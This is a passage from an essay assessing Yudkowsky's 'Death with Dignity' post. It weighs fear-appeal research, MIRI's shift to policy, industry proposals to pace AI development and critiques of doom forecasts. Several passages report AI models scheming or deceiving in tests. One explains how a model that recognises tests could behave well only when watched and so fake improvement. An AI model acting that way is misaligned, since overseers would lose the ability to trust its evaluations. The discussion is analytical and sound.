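These experiments are a poor guide to a research career for two other reasons. Fear worked about twice as well for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, as for things they have to keep doing (0.43 against 0.21), and alignment research takes years. The experimenters also measured the outcome on the same day in about four-fifths of the samples, so the average is weak evidence of how people feel after months of bad news.

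Yudkowsky's message is closest to those that describe a danger and then say the remedy may not work. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated such messages from those that didn't mention the remedy's effectiveness. They covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behavior as outcomes.

| What the message said about the remedy | Comparisons | Average effect | 95 per cent range |
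|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| It may not work | 17 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |

Even the messages that cast doubt on the remedy left people somewhat more inclined to use it than milder messages or none. But most of these doubts gave people little reason to abandon the remedy. One message, for example, was that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. None of the examples that Bigsby and Albarracín give is as bleak as Yudkowsky's estimate that the chance of success was near zero.

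A person can also avoid tetanus by getting vaccinated, whatever everyone else does, whereas no researcher can prevent an AI catastrophe alone. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, against 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, found 0.24 for similar subjects. Fear may therefore change what people think about a shared problem more easily than what they do about it, although each figure is based on fewer than 15 comparisons.

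Yudkowsky offered his readers a substitute goal, telling them that dignity, unlike survival, was something they could obtain. Researchers in the fear-appeal experiments told participants how to avoid the danger, so the results cannot show whether a substitute goal would keep anyone working. AI_WAIFU's refusal suggests that such a goal fails to motivate at least some people.

### Gloom about the climate

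Portia's comment about how climate activists cope with despair described committed people in a long struggle, much like alignment researchers, but there was no control group. The largest experiment on climate messages had one, though its participants were less comparable to alignment researchers.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

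The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. They also reduced the number of trees people planted. Among people who already doubted climate change, the messages lowered support for climate policies, even though some of these skeptics became more willing to share.

Gloom may make people talk more and do less, but Vlasceanu and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the drop in tree planting. Dwelling on an enormous problem might make planting a few trees seem pointless, or people may have run out of patience, since the approaches that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation also reduced planting, and that exercise was not especially gloomy. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained and five other approaches appeared to help, but the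 gloomy messages were not among them.

Another possibility is that people who had agreed to share something felt they had done their part. The data give this little support, since in every group those willing to share also planted more trees. That pattern does not rule out the explanation, because people who care about the climate would tend to do both.

Sorting numbers for a few minutes to get trees planted is very different from doing alignment research for a living. Researchers have colleagues, a salary and probably a much deeper interest in the problem, all of which may protect them against a discouraging message, but they also have more to lose if the work turns out to be futile. The experiment is more useful as a warning about what to measure. Most of the encouraging reports from Yudkowsky's readers were statements of intention in a comment thread, which are closer to sharing a post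 than to planting a tree.

A linked study should also make people less sure of their guesses about how such messages affect others. In it, academics and members of the public tried to predict how each approach would affect Americans. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but on tree planting neither group did better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would have any effect. Bensinger and AI_WAIFU were making similar predictions when they argued about which attitude would keep people working.

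### More people in the field

The AI safety field has grown since the post. In rough head counts published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, about 300 of them on technical problems. His estimate for 2025 was about 1,100, with 600 on technical problems. The post did not empty the field, but these figures cannot show whether it helped or hurt.

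Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of about 40 per cent a year. If the post put off 100 people who would otherwise have joined, the field would have reached 1,200 without it, growing by 44 per cent a year. If the post instead brought in 100 people, the field would have reached only 1,000 without it, growing by 36 per cent a year. The field grows quickly in every case, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Yudkowsky had not posted. McAleese's estimates are probably too rough to reveal a difference of 100 people.

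ChatGPT appeared eight months after the post, and governments, donors and AI companies all began to take more interest in safety. These changes alone could account for most of the growth. They could also help explain why technical work doubled while other work, such as policy, grew fivefold. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and demand for people who understood policy would have risen whatever Yudkowsky had written. The faster growth of non-technical work is therefore not clear evidence that he persuaded people that technical research was hopeless.

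A head count also doesn't distinguish discouraged researchers from eager ones. The leading researcher whose loss of motivation Ladish described would add one to the count in 2022 and, if still in the job, one in 2025.

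## What MIRI did next, and how the post's forecasts have fared

MIRI kept working after the post, although some readers had taken it to mean that the institute had given up. Outsiders could see little of this work at first. During 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans, continued some of its older research on a smaller scale and talked with other people in the field. It also helped set up a shared office for groups such as Redwood Research, the kind of team Bensinger thought might be able to use a miracle. MIRI published no newsletters between July 2022 and April 2024.

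### A strategy without the joke

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of research because, he wrote, the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them from careless or malicious users. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

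MIRI changed its staffing to match. Stewart (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that Soares had moved from chief executive to president and that the communications team expected to grow considerably. A new team of two, which hoped to have five to eight members by the end of the year, would work out the technical side of AI regulation. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) described its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It believed that nothing less would prevent disaster, but acknowledged that policymakers deal mostly in compromise.

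MIRI was hiring, so it had hardly given up, but Bourgon was not hopeful. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. His reasoning was much the same as in the 2022 post, though he did not use the word "dignity": even when every option is poor, people should find the best one and work on it.

The charge of giving up fits one part of the new position. Yudkowsky and Soares now thought that humanity should not even attempt to align a superintelligence at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to become smarter first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and the enhanced people to work on alignment. In April 2022 Yudkowsky had told a commenter that there would not be time for human enhancement, though he favored starting anyway. He and Soares now intended a long halt to provide that time.

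That means the halt may have to last a very long time. A commenter on Bourgon's announcement thought mind uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so governments would have to keep their agreement for generations. Another worried that even the kindest human, given superhuman powers and millions of years of subjective time, might destroy everyone else by accident. Someone suggested uploading many people and enhancing them slowly, so that none became much more powerful than the others. This might reduce the danger, but it would also lengthen the halt.

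### Whether MIRI changed its mind

Yudkowsky had written in the post that the problem was not primarily a social and political one of getting people to listen, but less than two years later that was MIRI's main work. Bourgon explained that MIRI had long put more hope in a technical solution, in which somebody aligned an AGI and used it to stop the others, because the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious. MIRI's focus changed because it had even less hope that anyone would find the technical solution, and because its efforts to reach the public had gone better than it expected.

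Bourgon gave several examples. The models behind ChatGPT were more impressive than some of his colleagues had expected, which made them think AGI might need few or no new ideas. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At the start of 2023, Bourgon would not have predicted that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, would open a Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom) while senators and their staff took notes.

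MIRI had therefore changed its mind about politics, but hardly at all about the danger. Suppose it had given a technical solution a 1 per cent chance and a political one 0.2 per cent, and that by 2024 the two figures had swapped. The best use of its staff would have shifted from technical research to political work, while its estimate of the chance of survival would have stayed almost the same.

The treaty MIRI wanted would also bind the company that Yudkowsky had expected to go ahead after others backed off. Yudkowsky had advised would-be regulators to win a ban on gain-of-function research first, for practice, but MIRI went straight to the harder problem of regulating AI.

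One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement of the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium and long term. For the next one to three years, this person expected more from technical work on safety standards, and from persuading government scientists and the companies' own decision makers, than from a campaign for regulation. A reader feared that MIRI would achieve little in politics and would put people off technical research.

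Others thought MIRI had moved on too quickly from its failure. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, the user Benquo said the post should have led to an open inquiry into what had gone wrong, "not just a pivot". Benquo argued that the movement Yudkowsky started had mainly produced OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe, and paid jobs for safety researchers he mostly does not respect. Habryka replied that he had spent hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, on such inquiries, and that they had mostly left him disappointed and more distant from the community.

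Another participant thought the main change was in MIRI's manner. Before 2022, they said, MIRI had been much more willing to play along with AI companies and effective altruists, and since then it had been much more willing to criticize them openly. After reading "Death with Dignity", a third participant had stopped believing that MIRI was working on a plan and had concluded that they would have to take responsibility for the problem themselves. P. and Aditya had reacted the same way in the original thread.

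### The book and the fundraiser

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and MIRI asked the public for money at the end of that year. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a list of MIRI's projects with their costs and results. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, answered that MIRI was looking for donors who would fund unusual long shots, most of which would fail, in return for "the occasional home run".

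The employee called the theoretical research on agents and the book clear successes, and said a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The reader pointed out that other charities with constantly changing projects manage to tell donors what they have learned, and asked how MIRI knew that its successes had achieved anything valuable.

It is hard to say whether the book succeeded. It attracted eminent supporters and much argument, but it was meant to help bring about a halt, and no government had agreed to one by December 2026. The employee thought donors could learn little about MIRI's next projects from its past, since it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. Bensinger was still pressing AI companies in 2026 to speak more plainly about the danger.

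### Warnings from inside the model

Yudkowsky made three forecasts in the post's opening that people can check before any AI catastrophe. The first was that research like Chris Olah's would, at best, let someone give a highly speculative warning that a model might be planning to deceive its operators. He based this on the rate of progress at the time, so a sudden acceleration would not have proved him wrong. A critic of his later list of lethalities thought, judging from recent work, that AI models might be much easier to interpret than Yudkowsky supposed.

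Researchers have made real progress since. In 2024 a team at Anthropic that included Olah found millions of patterns of activity inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to recognizable concepts, some related to deception.

But researchers who can identify many patterns inside a model may still fail to recognize a plan to deceive, which would probably involve many such patterns over many steps. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that AI models sometimes show awareness of their own situation, and called this a symptom of something inside them "which we can neither fully explain or predict". This supports Yudkowsky's forecast, because if the people who build the models cannot fully explain them, a warning based on their inner workings is likely to be uncertain.

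Yudkowsky did not foresee that the clearest warnings would come from watching what models do. He imagined a researcher examining a model's numbers and guessing at its plans. Since then, Anthropic's Claude has schemed in tests, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has made antisemitic remarks. People observed this behavior directly, though it does not reveal a model's motives.

### Managers who carry on

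The second forecast was that managers would go ahead despite such a warning, and that the signal would soon vanish.

Companies have kept building more capable models since these faults became known, as Yudkowsky expected. But they are not as helpless as the managers in his story, because they have learned to correct some of the faults in today's models. A fault that they really repair is no longer a reason to stop building.

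A pessimist may suspect that some of these repairs only hid the problem from the tests. A model with the kind of awareness Clark described might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 40 per cent of tests and its successor in only 4 per cent. The successor may really be better. But it would get the same score if it recognized 90 per cent of the tests and behaved well in those, while still breaking the rules 40 per cent of the time in the rest.

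Developers therefore need a way to tell a repaired model from one that has learned to behave well only in certain situations. Better tools for reading a model's inner workings might provide one, so the second forecast depends partly on the first.

How companies handle today's models is also weak evidence of how they would handle one that might be able to kill everyone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2023 post "Success without dignity" that with some luck, humanity might avoid catastrophe even if it did not handle AI especially well.

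### One company's restraint

Yudkowsky's third forecast was that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. No leading company has stopped on its own, so the forecast hasn't been tested. But many people in the industry now argue publicly as if he was right that other companies would still have an incentive to continue.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Their request suggests they doubted that a company could safely slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google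 DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

In November, Amodei proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that companies be required to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his proposal is far less than MIRI is asking for.

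A short wait may be possible even without everyone's agreement. A company with a six-month lead could wait 90 days and still be about three months ahead, but a second wait would use up the rest of its lead. Meta, which Yudkowsky had named as the likely spoiler, was some way behind in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although it had not scored Meta's strongest version. The best Chinese models with publicly available weights were some months behind the leaders. So one company could probably hold back briefly, but not for the decades that human enhancement might take.

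The proposals have critics on both sides. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic had also circulated a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Some safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because under Anthropic's bill the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

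Yudkowsky had also written that people do not suddenly become more reasonable when they are frightened. The letter and the executives' support for a slowdown count somewhat against this, since he had not described a future in which the heads of rival laboratories asked for common limits. But in early December 2026 the limits were still only proposals, and the companies were still competing and may continue to do so until someone restrains them all.

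### Asking for a date

These forecasts concern how people behave on the way to catastrophe. The central forecast, that nearly everyone will die, is much harder to check. In the original thread, a user called Jiro asked whether Yudkowsky would admit he had been on the wrong track if two years passed without serious danger from a hostile AI. Yudkowsky replied that his timelines were "mostly (substantially over 50%) not that short", and asked where Jiro had got the impression that they were short.

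Jiro accepted this but asked for a number of years after which Yudkowsky would have to lose confidence, without asking for more time. Jiro argued that a forecaster who never names a date can exaggerate the urgency at no risk. Another user offered to admit being wrong if they were both "still alive and free" in twenty years. Jiro replied that this user was not the one readers were treating as an authority.

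Chris Leong, another commenter, doubted that Yudkowsky should stake his reputation on a date. Leong thought that doing so might lead a few people to take safety a little more seriously, but that many more might stop taking it seriously if Yudkowsky later had to recant. This is a practical reason for Yudkowsky to avoid a date, but it doesn't help readers decide how much to believe him.

Before the post, Yudkowsky had written in an essay on forecasting AGI that he disliked naming years, but that his behavior seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". Most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll on the question in the autumn of 2023. Their median forecast was nine years, or about 2032, and one of them expected AGI to take 52 years.

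Given these dates, a few years without catastrophe should change people's minds only slightly. The table shows how likely someone should think Yudkowsky's theory is by December 2026, if they gave it a 50 per cent chance in April 2022 and expected no catastrophe if he was wrong. It assumes that if he is right, the chance of catastrophe is the same in each year, and that AGI would lead to catastrophe almost at once.

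| Median date of catastrophe if he is right | Chance of none by December 2026 if he is right | Belief in his theory, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 52% | 34% |
| April 2032 | 72% | 42% |
| April 2050 | 89% | 47% |

Someone who started at 99 per cent and expected the catastrophe around 2050 would now be at 98.9. Jiro was right that a missed deadline should count against the forecast, but it only counts for much if the deadline was early. In a later discussion, someone proposed checking in 2028 whether things were still all right. A commenter objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not refute them.

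The dispute also covers more than the arrival of AGI. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, so if nobody builds a superintelligence, humanity's survival will not be evidence against it.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treated the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom and criticized it for lacking the evidence its title had led them to expect. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question, as MIRI does.

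The book compares training an AI with evolution, as Yudkowsky's 2022 list had done. Barnett and colleagues thought this was a poor comparison because developers can adjust a model's parameters much more finely than evolution can shape a brain through its genes. They saw the models' well-known misbehavior, such as scheming in tests, as recognizably human failures rather than signs of alien drives. They also pointed out that developers had improved safety gradually over successive generations of models, whereas Yudkowsky says humanity gets only one real attempt.

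A LessWrong reader who considered the essay a high-quality critique responded to the last point. The reader argued that people are learning to align weak models a little better each time, but that this does not remove the one critical try, which comes when a system is strong enough that a failure would be fatal. Each side can accept the other's observations so far, but they disagree about whether good behavior in weak models is evidence about strong ones. Yudkowsky and an anonymous participant had the same disagreement in September 2021.

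Barnett had earlier complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. One commenter replied that it makes no sense to call a theory unfalsifiable by itself, because a test has to distinguish it from some other theory. The commenter said people worried about doom had made plenty of predictions that set them apart from those who thought AGI impossible in their lifetimes or expected it to behave like a tool. But they had made none that set them apart from someone who also expected powerful AI agents and a good outcome, so the hopeful theory was just as hard to test as the gloomy one.

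Someone objected with an example in which one theory implies that the sky is green, a second that it is not green, and a third that it could be either. Only the third is unfalsifiable in the usual sense, because no observation could contradict it. By this standard Yudkowsky's central claim is falsifiable, since it rules out building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and surviving. But people cannot observe the outcome until it is too late to use what they learn, and if he is right, nobody will survive to record it.

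### Judging the forecaster

When people can't test a forecast, they may look at the forecaster's record instead. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay prompted by "Death with Dignity", disputes the common belief that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good. It argues that some of his older beliefs about technology proved wrong and that others, still unresolved, look overconfident in hindsight. It also calls the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon "very damaging if it's actually widely adopted in the community".

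Clara Collier made a related criticism in her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. For years Yudkowsky had been skeptical of neural networks, which later became the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and he has admitted that mistake. But Collier noted that he and Soares had reached the same conclusions about the new technology as about the old, and she thought this showed they were not learning from events.

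The MIRI employee who had defended the fundraiser replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. The employee said that any system capable enough to end wars or extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks made this worse because their makers understand them less. The employee used Yudkowsky's analogy of playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can be confident that it will win even though you cannot predict its moves. The employee added that models had begun to show the deception, hacking and unexpected drives that MIRI had warned about for years.

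A critic in the same discussion accused the employee of defending a milder claim than the book's. The critic found it reasonable to say that a superintelligence would be hard to make safe, but considered the claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone much more specific. A superintelligence might instead strike a deal with people, or have no goals of its own and remain a tool. The critic thought that ruling out such cases required knowing how the actual machines would work, so a poor record of predicting this was relevant.

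The chess analogy has a weakness here too. People are confident that Stockfish will win because it has beaten strong players in many games and because both sides agree on what winning means. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's critics dispute, among other things, whether one would oppose us.
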